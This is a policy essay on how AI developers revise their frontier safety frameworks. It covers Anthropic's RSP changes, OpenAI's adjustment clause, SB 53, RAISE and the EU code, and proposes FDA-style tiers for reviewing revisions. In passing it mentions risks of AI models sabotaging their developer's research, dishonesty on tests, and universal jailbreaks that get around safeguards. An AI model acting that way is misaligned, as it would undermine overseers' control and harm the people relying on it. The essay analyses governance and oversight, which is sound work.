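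The footnote listed thieves the security standard did not have to stop. The old version expressly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a government. The new version excluded any insider who was sophisticated or state-compromised, even if not both.

| Insider who might steal the model | Version 2.1 | Version 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Highly sophisticated and working for a state | Excluded | Excluded |
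| Sophisticated but not working for a state | Not expressly excluded | Excluded |
| Working for a state but not sophisticated | Not expressly excluded | Excluded |
| Neither | Not excluded | Not excluded |

In the change log, Anthropic argued that neither group mattered much to the dangers ASL-3 addressed. The weapons risk came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards. This was more likely to result from a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards on almost any request, than from an employee stealing the model, which few employees could do anyway. The other danger was that AI systems would sabotage the company's own research, which they could generally do without being stolen.

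The argument about sabotage is sound, but the one about weapons is weaker. Although a jailbreak may well be more likely than a theft, a single thief who posted the model online could give as many people access to it as a jailbreak could. Few employees are capable of such a theft, which makes it less likely but wouldn't reduce the damage.

The timing is also a problem, because Anthropic narrowed a requirement about a week before it first had to meet it. The change log does not show whether the company could have met the old requirement. If it could not, it changed the standard to fit its security; otherwise, it might have been able to delay the revision until after the release. Anthropic published the change and its reasons, but called it a "minor revision" on its updates page, and no outside reviewer had to check that description.

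### The end of the unilateral pledge to pause

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite. In version 2.2 (2025), Anthropic had publicly promised that it would neither train nor release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, explains that in practice this committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

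Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Most of the stronger safeguards are now in the second group, and the policy states that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Adequate safeguards are not ready | Do not train or deploy the model | Delay in two competitive situations; otherwise the company decides |
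| Safeguards for much more capable models | Requirements for Anthropic | Recommendations for the industry, with separate company plans |
| Goals for future safety work | No published roadmap required | A public roadmap of goals that are not hard commitments |
| Reports | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months |
| Outside review | Expert input on assessments | Public review of risk reports in certain cases |

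Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models, which could dramatically speed up AI research. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with such a model can make such an argument. Anthropic will then delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

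Neither promise applies if a competitor is close behind and has weak safeguards. A company is under the most pressure to hurry in that situation, and the old pledge would have held it back. Anthropic may still choose to pause, as version 3.1 made explicit in April, but the policy does not require it.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that a pause by one company could make the world less safe. If Anthropic stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company admitted that this had not yet happened but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

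Anthropic (2026) added in its post announcing the change that the old thresholds had been hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a longer laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous. More powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

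Another reason was that federal policy had moved towards competitiveness and growth. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. Some of the highest safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. The post cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its future safeguards so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

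Anthropic deserves credit for revising its policy openly rather than keeping a hollow promise. The argument about competitors is harder to assess, because it depends on how far others would get during a pause and how much Anthropic's continued presence improves their behaviour. Anthropic also benefits commercially from the conclusion. It had to persuade its own board, whereas a drug company arguing for a lower reporting category would have to persuade the FDA.

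### What version 3.0 added

The roadmap sets dated goals for security, alignment and other safety work. Anthropic says it will try not to make a goal less ambitious simply because it can't meet it. One goal was to build an internal system that found jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's public bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company completed this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. It also keeps the original wording available, so readers can check a finished goal against it.

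Anthropic's risk reports describe the dangers of its models, the safeguards in use, and why the company believes the benefits justify the remaining risk. Anthropic must then either keep to the safeguards it described or "track and report noteworthy changes", generally in the next report, so the public could learn of a change several months after it happened. Anthropic can now use this process to change some details that would once have required a policy revision.

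Anthropic must get an outside review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the company has removed so much information that readers could not judge the report's conclusions. The reviewer receives a nearly complete copy and has 30 days to comment publicly. Since version 3.2, in April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has had the power to approve the choice of reviewers and to request a review itself.

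METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought these models could plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research by then. Anthropic could remove confidential information from the review, but METR could disclose that material had been removed and whether this affected its findings.

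A published disagreement of this kind is an improvement over the earlier versions. But METR was reviewing Anthropic's assessment of its models, and version 3.4 does not require such a review when Anthropic changes the policy itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes a section on recent policy changes, so a reviewer may comment on a revision, but only after it takes effect.

### A threshold reworded twice

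Version 3.0 set the threshold that METR examined at the point where a model could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the productivity of researchers or the rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April, version 3.1 specified the second meaning.

Anthropic narrowed the threshold again in July, in version 3.4. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement, so it excludes cases where AI only offsets a slowdown in other progress. For example, if AI tools double the pace of research, but that pace would otherwise have halved because other improvements are drying up, the overall pace stays the same and the threshold is not met. This definition is reasonable, but it means that AI could be doing far more of the research without triggering the threshold.

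The wording matters because a model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it crosses this threshold. The required outside review and the promises to delay both depend on that conclusion.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. A day earlier, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. But the policy defines a highly capable model by what that model can do, so it is unclear whether the filing triggered the extra duties.

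Anthropic described the April rewording as mostly a clarification, but acknowledged in the change log that some changes were substantive. Other revisions mixed stricter and looser rules. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose when it has removed material from a public risk report. It also lets Anthropic limit access to the complete report to as few as 200 employees, whereas all staff with regular clearance could see it before. Anthropic explained that it was growing and that some of the information was highly sensitive. A single label such as "minor" or "clarification" would not describe that revision well.

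### The critics' case

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety and others published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning about its dangers, and of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges". It concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". According to the centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the centre led the effort, and the statement had more than 1,000 signatories after six days.

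The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart, Machine Intelligence Research Institute head Nate Soares, and Guillaume Verdon, a prominent advocate of faster AI development. People with such different views of AI risk presumably signed for different reasons, so the number of signatories is little help in judging which criticism is strongest.

The statement does not list the revisions it refers to. "Weakened" fairly describes the change to the pledge to pause, since Anthropic now makes no promise in some situations where it used to promise to stop. "Quietly" does not fit version 3.0, which Anthropic announced in a long post explaining what it had given up. It better fits version 2.2, a change to one footnote that the company called minor.

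Other critics think the policy has focused on the wrong harms from the start. Heidy Khlaaf, the chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues that Anthropic has concentrated on future catastrophes and neglected harm from present systems, such as ordinary chatbot errors. According to AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, she thinks the company is dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. On her view, a better procedure for revising the policy would not help much, because the policy leaves out the harms that matter most.

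In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, still thought that stopping or pausing AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but he wrote that developers needed to slow down enough to proceed safely (Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). He proposed legislation that would include risk assessments, audits and limits on the speed of AI self-improvement. On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

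That pause is evidence against the claim that Anthropic will never slow down without a binding pledge. But it covers only general release, while the old pledge also covered training. Amodei described the company's recent measures as voluntary first steps that it hopes to formalise over time. Until then, Anthropic can end them without revising its policy.

### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's policy lets the company relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. A clause in the April 2025 version applies if another developer releases a system whose capabilities OpenAI would rate "High" or "Critical", its two levels of severe risk, without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then adjust the safeguards it requires for that type of risk, such as biological weapons or hacking, on certain conditions:

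- OpenAI judges that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The reasoning is that a safeguard achieves less once a similar model is available without it. If anyone can get dangerous instructions from a competitor's model, blocking the same instructions in OpenAI's model prevents fewer attacks. But the clause ties OpenAI's minimum safeguards to those of a less careful company, so if that company has almost none, OpenAI could satisfy the comparison with weak ones. The condition about overall risk is then the only real limit, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

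The clause somewhat resembles the FDA's pre-agreed change protocols, because OpenAI has described a possible change and its conditions in advance. Unlike those protocols, it includes no measurable limit, and OpenAI approved the conditions itself. OpenAI could use the clause without revising the framework, so the procedure for revisions might never apply. OpenAI promises to acknowledge an adjustment publicly but gives no deadline.

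*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the April 2025 version, found the new structure more sensible than the old one. But it concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment", because the sections on safeguards generally don't specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work. If the required level of assurance was never written down, OpenAI could lower it without revising the text.

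### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power, but its framework rules apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", they must publish the new version and "a justification for that modification within 30 days". The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

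The act does not define "material", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change is material. The developer must publish a justification, but the act does not require that anyone find it convincing.

New York's RAISE Act became law in December 2025, and the legislature amended it in 2026 to follow California's approach closely. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it gives large developers 30 days to publish a material modification and the reasons for it. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

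The EU's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it. Signatories must give the European Commission's AI Office access to the unredacted text of an updated framework "within five business days" of confirming the update, though the public may get only a summary. They must also keep a change log explaining how and why the framework changed.

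The code carries no fines, but since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Rule | Who learns of the revision | Latest date | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | The public | The day it takes effect | Notice before, or on the same day |
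| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | The public, in practice | None set | No fixed timing |
| SB 53 | The public | 30 days after the modification | Notice after |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public | 30 days after the modification | Notice after |
| EU code | The AI Office | Five business days after the developer confirms the update | Notice after |

None of these rules requires an outside body to approve a revision before it takes effect. The EU comes closest to supervision, because the Commission can later demand information and require a provider to reduce a serious risk.

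Suppose a developer loosens its framework on Monday 1 March 2027 and releases a new model on 10 March. The AI Office would have access to the revised framework by 8 March, two days before the release. Under the state laws, the public might not see the revision or the reasons for it until 31 March, three weeks after the release. Anthropic's own rule is stricter and would require it to publish the new text by 1 March, but its board could change that rule in the same way as the rest of the policy.

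### Two sets of documents

These laws may not apply to the policies that critics argue about. In version 3.0 of its RSP, Anthropic explained that where legal requirements such as SB 53 differ from the RSP, it addresses them in separate documents, including its Frontier Compliance Framework. OpenAI similarly published a second framework on 28 May 2026 to meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* remained the foundation of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law.

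OpenAI presents its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the framework that the EU code requires. According to BlockPort's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reviews the document at least every 12 months, and executives such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose updates.

A developer could therefore drop a pledge from its voluntary framework without making a material modification to its legal one. It is uncertain whether a court would accept that separation, particularly if the legal framework relies on the voluntary one. But developers have a reason to keep the two separate, because SB 53 penalises a developer that fails to follow its own legal framework, and every extra promise in that framework adds to its potential liability. Drug companies had a similar reason to leave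 details out of their approved files.

Federal law could still displace the state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and asked for proposals for a federal statute to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and in May 2026 OpenAI was still writing its framework to comply with California's law. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing their rules on revisions, American developers would be left with their own procedures and, for those that have signed it, the European code.

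## Could AI safety policy revisions be sorted into similar tiers?

Frontier safety frameworks have some of the features that let the FDA sort changes to drugs and devices into tiers by risk. They are written documents, only about a dozen companies have published one, and readers can compare each version with the last. Nobody seems to have proposed similar tiers for revisions to these frameworks, so the scheme below is only an illustration assembled from the FDA's rules.

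California's law comes closest to having tiers, since developers must publish and justify material modifications but not other changes. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) proposes that developers also list every material change to a commitment and say whether it makes the commitment stronger or weaker. Zhu compared successive versions of seven developers' frameworks. The eight revisions that developers explained contained 392 material changes. For 64 percent of these changes, the developer did not say both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30 percent, the developer did not mention the change even in general terms. A regulator that relied on developers' summaries would miss many of the changes it was supposed to sort.

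### The "FDA for AI" debate

People who write about an "FDA for AI" mostly discuss whether AI models should need government approval, not how a government should treat changes to a company's safety policy. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, describe the FDA's system as approval regulation: the regulator makes a company test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. Needing approval gives the company a reason to test in the way the regulator wants. Because new drugs tend to earn more than old ones and each needs approval, the company also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

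Approval regulation works only if the regulator can identify the product and the companies that make it, observe their tests and measure the risks. Drug regulators often know the likely harms in advance. For example, researchers have studied liver damage thoroughly enough that a regulator knows what to measure and how to estimate its probability.

Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI fits these conditions poorly. The regulated product is hard to define precisely, nobody can put reliable probabilities on some harms, and several companies may share in building and deploying one system. But they expect better tests and experience with other AI rules could help with some of these problems.

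The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favourable to approval. The institute, a British research body, interviewed 20 experts and concluded that the most general AI models are at least as complex as the FDA's highest-risk devices and could do as much harm. It recommends that developers get regulators' approval before releasing such models, and that they document and share the modifications they plan or can foresee. Sharing planned modifications resembles the FDA's pre-agreed change protocols, but the recommendation concerns changes to models rather than to safety policies. The institute also warns that the FDA mostly assesses products with narrow uses, and that regulators in new fields depend on industry for expertise.

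The AI Now Institute (2024) argues that the FDA's approach is best suited to particular applications of AI, where a regulator can more easily check that a product is safe and works. It warns that applying the approach to the general models underlying those applications may pose intractable problems.

Reviewing a policy avoids some of these difficulties, because a regulator can easily identify the document and the company responsible for it, and does not have to decide where one AI model ends and another begins. However, the risk of a revision is harder to measure. A drug company can test tablets made before and after a change, but no experiment shows how much a new sentence in a safety policy alters the chance of a catastrophe.

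### Which parts would bind the developer?

The first step, as with a drug's established conditions, is to list the parts of the framework that bind the developer. A reasonable list would contain:

- the capability thresholds, including the definitions of the models and harms they cover
- the safeguards that each threshold requires
- the conditions for halting training or release
- the testing schedule
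- the rules on outside review
- the amendment rule, which says who can change the framework and when the public learns of it

The first three items follow the elements that METR found common in developers' frameworks. Everything else, such as background on how terrorists might misuse a model, would be supportive information that the developer could rewrite freely. The list would be manageable, since Zhu traced 69 commitments in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, 41 in OpenAI's first framework and 33 in version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's.

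The tiers have to include changes to definitions and footnotes, because a few words can change what a promise covers. In March 2025 Meta replaced the published file of its framework without giving it a new version number. Zhu found that Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework no longer covered models that only matched the most advanced ones.

The amendment rule belongs on the list because a developer could otherwise relax it first and then change everything else under the relaxed version. The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company promised to update the public text "before any changes take effect". Under version 3.0, Anthropic can publish changes on the day they take effect, so the public is no longer guaranteed advance notice.

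### The test and the tiers

The second step is to grade any revision to a binding element. A suitable test is how far the revision could reduce protection against severe harm, such as an attack with a biological weapon. As with drugs, the grade would depend on the revision's potential effect, and the developer's own evidence could move the revision to a stricter tier but not a milder one. A developer that raises a threshold may argue, perhaps correctly, that none of its models comes close to the old threshold, but someone else has to check that argument.

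| Tier | When the revision may take effect | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prior-approval | After an outside body agrees | Raise a capability threshold; remove a required safeguard; drop a condition for halting; loosen the amendment rule |
| Notify-first | 30 days after the body receives notice, unless it objects | Test every four months instead of every three; replace a safeguard with one the developer considers equally strong |
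| Report-later | At once, with a description in the next quarterly report | Add a test; shorten a deadline; rename a committee without changing its powers |

Corrections to spelling or layout would need no report. The reports are quarterly, unlike a drug company's annual report, because frameworks change quickly.

Some revisions are easy to assign to a tier. Meta's first framework said the company would not release a model that reached its "high" risk threshold. According to Zhu, the 2026 version allows release if safeguards bring the risk down to a moderate level. This change loosens a condition for halting, so it would need prior approval, though a reviewer might well accept it. Microsoft used to discuss improvements to its framework every six months and now does so at least every twelve months. This weakens a commitment but changes no threshold or safeguard, so the report-later tier would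 be enough.

Other revisions need closer reading. One of Google DeepMind's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. Version 2.0 of the company's policy covered a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, and gave a doubling as an example. Version 3.0 says only "has been used" and gives no figure, while the company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions.

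The new threshold applies only after someone has used a model to speed up research, whereas the old one applied as soon as a model was able to. Safeguards could therefore take effect later. That is a good reason to require prior approval, even though Google DeepMind could reply that the figure was only an example and that actual use is easier to verify than potential use.

### Direction, baseline and a power to reclassify

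A revision that only strengthens the framework should take effect at once, for much the same reasons that a drug company can strengthen a warning without waiting. Anthropic made such a change in March 2025, when it promised to re-examine its capability thresholds each time it moved up to a new set of safeguards. Under the scheme, Anthropic would only have needed to describe the addition in its next report.

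Of the 306 changes to existing commitments that Zhu classified, 54 strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Zhu counted these as weakenings. A tiered system could likewise grade each revision by the part that weakens the commitment most, but let the developer split the revision so that the stricter part takes effect immediately while the looser part waits for review.

A change that appears to strengthen a policy can also do harm. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy gave it a reason not to declare that it had reached a threshold, because reaching one would trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Adding an expensive requirement could increase that temptation. This is a reason for the outside body to read such changes after they take effect, but probably not a reason to delay them.

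The developer should compare each revision with the last version the outside body accepted, which serves as the approved baseline. Suppose that version requires tests every 12 weeks, and six revisions each add two weeks. Each revision alone might belong in the report-later tier, but together they double the interval to 24 weeks. The outside body should keep its own dated copy of the baseline, because Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a framework file under the same version label. Most of the differences were trivial, but a reader would have needed both files to know that.

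The outside body also needs the power to move a revision up a tier, because the developer sorts its own revisions first and has a reason to choose the least strict tier. During the 30-day window, the outside body would check that choice, as the FDA does with a CBE-30, and could keep the revision from taking effect if it thought the revision needed approval.

### Anthropic's security footnote

Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the ASL-3 security standard had to stop fewer kinds of insider from stealing model weights, the files that make up a model. Anthropic called the revision minor, but fair readers could disagree about whether it was. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted it in *Ryan Greenblatt's Quick takes* in May 2025. The standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to "systems that process model weights". Anthropic had not explained the phrase or said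 how many employees had such access, and Greenblatt thought it might be a large share of the technical staff.

Greenblatt also pointed out that criminal hackers often break in through an employee's account. Excluding insiders from the standard could therefore weaken protection against outsiders it still covered. The standard also had to last until models reached the next threshold, when they might be much more valuable to steal.

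The change could arguably go in a milder tier. Besides the reasons in its change log, Anthropic said it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, under a policy that allowed it to use a higher standard than it was sure the model needed. Greenblatt himself did not think somewhat lower security for that model was a very big deal.

Prior approval still seems the better choice, because after the revision a required safeguard no longer had to protect against some groups of thieves, and outsiders could not tell how large those groups were. But even under the notify-first tier, with its 30-day wait, the footnote issued on 14 May 2025 could not have applied until 13 June, after Opus 4's release on 22 May. Anthropic would have had to give notice by 22 April, meet the old standard at release or delay the model.

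Greenblatt suspected that Anthropic might have been out of compliance before it changed the footnote, although he listed several ways it could have stayed compliant. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to the post and defended late changes in principle, arguing that a company may understand a risk better as a release approaches and honestly conclude that a lower standard is enough. Greenblatt answered that a safety policy is useful partly because people can comment on it before it applies. Cotton-Barratt largely accepted this and suggested that companies allow at least a short public comment period before each change. The notify-first tier would provide such a period if its notices were public.

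### Anthropic's version 3.0

Zhu found 86 material changes between versions 2.2 and 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy. Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 commitments, strengthened four and added 26. No single tier fits a revision of that size, but its parts can be sorted separately.

| Part of the revision | Tier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Two narrower promises to delay replace the pledge to pause | Prior-approval | Loosens a condition for halting |
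| Security against theft by states becomes a recommendation to the industry | Prior-approval | Removes a safeguard planned for later models |
| The threshold for AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job disappears | Prior-approval | Leaves only a higher threshold for AI research |
| Anthropic no longer promises to keep a list of other capabilities that may need stronger safeguards | Notify-first | Could delay the response to a new danger |
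| Commitments on security audits move to a separate compliance document | Notify-first | Less specific wording, outside the policy's amendment rule |
| The safety roadmap and risk reports begin | Report-later | Adds disclosure |
| Anthropic promises to try to match a competitor's better safeguard at similar cost | Report-later | Adds a duty |

According to Zhu, Anthropic did not mention in its explanation that it had ended the capability list or moved the audit commitments. Unless Anthropic was required to list every change, an outside body might not have known there were changes to sort.

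Readers disagree more about the revision as a whole. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of GovAI first reacted badly to version 3.0 and then became more positive. They noted that Anthropic had kept its existing safeguards, and that the risk reports would cover some models used only inside the company. The old pledge also had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent protection.

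Readers who give that footnote a lot of weight may think version 3.0 mostly states openly what was already true. Others may reply that the starting point has changed. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if competitors did not match them, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will add more if its competitors do or if it has a clear lead.

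The two readers can sort the revision without agreeing on its net effect. Both can see that the pledge to pause became weaker, so that part needs prior approval. The footnote then becomes an argument for approving the change.

Splitting the revision may not be realistic, though. The new reports and roadmap were partly meant to compensate for dropping the pledge, and a company that had to keep the pledge might decide not to offer them. The outside body should therefore judge the whole package, even though the bad parts stay in their stricter tier regardless of the good ones.

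### OpenAI's adjustment clause

OpenAI's framework lets the company relax some safeguards if a competitor releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that clause in April 2025. Under similar tiers, the change would have needed prior approval because it made required safeguards depend partly on another company's behaviour.

OpenAI listed the clause in its change log. But according to Zhu, the log did not mention a new footnote about models made by compressing or fine-tuning a model below the "High" threshold, which ordinarily need no further safety measures. It also did not mention that OpenAI had dropped a promise to keep giving outside researchers and governments access for testing, leaving only a discretionary clause about outside evaluation.

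OpenAI's use of the clause is harder to place in a tier. One reader might treat the clause as a pre-agreed change protocol and ask only for a notice. Another might object that the clause has no measurable limit and that no outside body approved it.

The objection is convincing, so each use should count as a revision, even though the framework's text stays the same. The right tier depends on how many people can already get the same dangerous help from the competitor's model.

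Zhu provides some evidence of how consistently readers could apply such rules by having an AI model classify 710 commitments three times using the same written instructions. Agreement between the runs on whether a change was material was 0.92 to 0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was about 0.9 on whether Anthropic, OpenAI or another developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed a commitment. But no person other than Zhu did the same exercise independently, and the three runs may share mistakes because they used the same model. The model also did not have to judge how much protection a weakening could remove, which is the hardest part of choosing a tier.

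### What the comparison lacks

The FDA compares a changed drug with one it has approved, but no outside body has accepted an AI developer's safety framework as adequate. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, points out that no current law requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate. A tiered scheme would therefore have to measure changes against whatever each company had written. A company that had promised a lot would need permission to come down to the level of a competitor that had promised little and would have little to file. That would be unfair to the company that promised more and could discourage others from making ambitious promises.

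Outside assessments could help set a starting point, though a developer can ignore a bad score. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve developers against 65 criteria and found that some had weakened their commitments without a clear justification.

ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) goes further and proposes minimum federal standards for the frameworks of the largest developers. The regulator would update the standards periodically and could relax a technical requirement as safety science advanced, but could not lower the margin of safety. With such a minimum in place, a company with stricter promises could be allowed to relax them more easily, as long as it stayed well above the minimum.

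A regulator would still need something to measure. It can check whether a tablet dissolves in the required time, but AI safety frameworks contain few numerical limits, and some developers have removed the ones they had. xAI's framework used to require that a model be dishonest less than half the time on a particular test. Zhu found that the June 2026 version replaced this limit with a general description of acceptable risk.

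Anthropic decided in version 3.0 that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. It now recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that the risk is under control, and acknowledges that companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. This flexibility is useful when nobody knows which safeguards will work, but it also makes it harder to show that a revision has lowered the standard.

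Proposals for legislation have a similar gap. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that OpenAI's plan for a federal law was much more detailed about overriding state laws than about how to measure risks, define thresholds or set up the bodies that would assess developers.

The FDA can also inspect a company's plants and records, while no regulator appears to routinely check whether AI developers follow their frameworks. About once a year, Anthropic commissions an outside review of whether it followed its policy's main procedures, but the review does not cover whether the results were safe. ARI proposes permanent teams of government examiners, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

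Finally, no outside body can refuse a revision. In June 2026 Anthropic asked Congress to give the government legal power to block or delay the deployment of models that pose catastrophic risks (Quartz, 2026). The government could then stop a dangerous release, but would not necessarily review the policy change that came before it.

Any such power would face legal challenges in the United States. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring government approval for tools that generate speech resembles prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before anyone has heard it. *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis, treats prior restraint mainly as an obstacle to classifying AI research as secret, and considers the limits on how agencies make rules the largest obstacle to approval regulation. The free-speech objection looks weaker for policy revisions, because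 the regulator would decide which safeguards a company must keep, not what a model may output.

### Who could receive the revisions?

Someone has to receive the notices and decide on the riskiest revisions. The candidates differ in their independence, their expertise and their power to stop a change.

| Recipient | Independence | Expertise and access | Power to stop a revision today |
|---|---|---|---|
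| Company board | Low, since it also oversees the business | Full access to the company | Yes, where the board must approve changes |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Moderate, with no financial stake but a role in the company's governance | Good access, but may need technical advice | No, the board only consults it |
| Outside reviewer such as METR | High if the developer controls neither its income nor its appointment | Strong expertise, but access depends on the developer | No |
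| State regulator | High | Little experience of assessing advanced AI | No, though a state can seek penalties afterwards |
| EU AI Office | High | Specialist staff and unredacted frameworks | No power to veto a revision in advance |
| Peer developers | Low, since they are competitors | Very strong expertise, but little access to each other's secrets | No |

Anthropic could give its trust a veto without waiting for a new law. Version 3.0 already requires both the board and the trust to approve a risk report if Anthropic decides to go ahead largely because competitors' models make its own contribution to the danger relatively small. The company could extend this rule to prior-approval revisions. The trust would also have to approve changes to the amendment rule, or the board could remove the veto.

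Outside reviewers would be more independent, but there are too few of them. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for the reviews it wants, and ARI sees no healthy market for outside review. A reviewer that depends on one developer's fees may also hesitate to refuse that developer anything. ARI proposes having developers pay into a fund run by the regulator and limiting how much of a reviewer's income can come from any one developer.

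State regulators are independent of the developers, and California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI. But prosecuting a company that breaks its published framework takes different skills from judging whether a new threshold is safe. A state would have to hire people who can make that judgment, and developers already compete for them.

The EU AI Office is better placed to start. Developers that have signed the EU code must send the Office each updated framework, so it could compare every version with the last without any new law, as Zhu points out. It could also tell a developer that a supposedly minor revision looked major. But the code doesn't give it the power to make the developer wait for its agreement.

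Peer developers would understand the technical arguments best, but a competitor might oppose a revision to slow its rival, or support one so that it could relax its own safeguards next. If competing companies agree on when each may release a model or which safeguards each must keep, a court could also find that they broke antitrust law, even if they meant to improve safety. Developers could publish separate comments on each other's revisions with less legal risk, but the comments would not block a revision.

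No candidate currently combines independence, expertise and the power to refuse. The most practical arrangement is probably for outside experts to assess a revision and a public authority to decide on it. Under ARI's similar plan, private reviewers could eventually check whether developers follow their frameworks, but only the government would judge whether those frameworks were good enough.

### Is review too slow for AI?

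A developer may object that a 30-day wait is too long when AI advances every month. Anthropic has already had trouble with advance approval inside the company. In 2024 it stopped specifying its tests in advance, partly because the most accurate ones changed too often for the board to keep approving them.

The scheme can allow for this by binding the developer to the threshold and the testing schedule but not to each test. Changes that strengthen the policy would take effect immediately. While a change that weakens it was under review, the developer could keep operating under the old safeguards, so it would lose some flexibility but would not have to stop work.

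That still leaves many revisions to review. Zhu counted 230 changes that weakened, removed or moved a commitment, three-quarters of all changes to existing commitments. If every one needed approval, a small agency would soon have a backlog. Most would have to go into the lower tiers, but Zhu's figures do not show how many could seriously reduce protection. The number of changes also varies a lot between revisions. Zhu found only five material changes to 61 commitments between versions 3.0 and 3.1 of Anthropic's policy.

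A developer may occasionally need to loosen a safeguard quickly. During a large cyberattack, for example, a filter might stop hospitals from using a model to repair their systems. The outside body could allow an exception with a fixed end date, much as the FDA speeds up its review during a drug shortage.

A slow or unpredictable reviewer would do more lasting damage. Williams and Freund think current frameworks will not stay adequate and developers should not settle too early on one approach. If every large revision took a year to approve, companies would keep outdated policies, including thresholds that no longer matched the dangers.

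### Would companies write vaguer policies?

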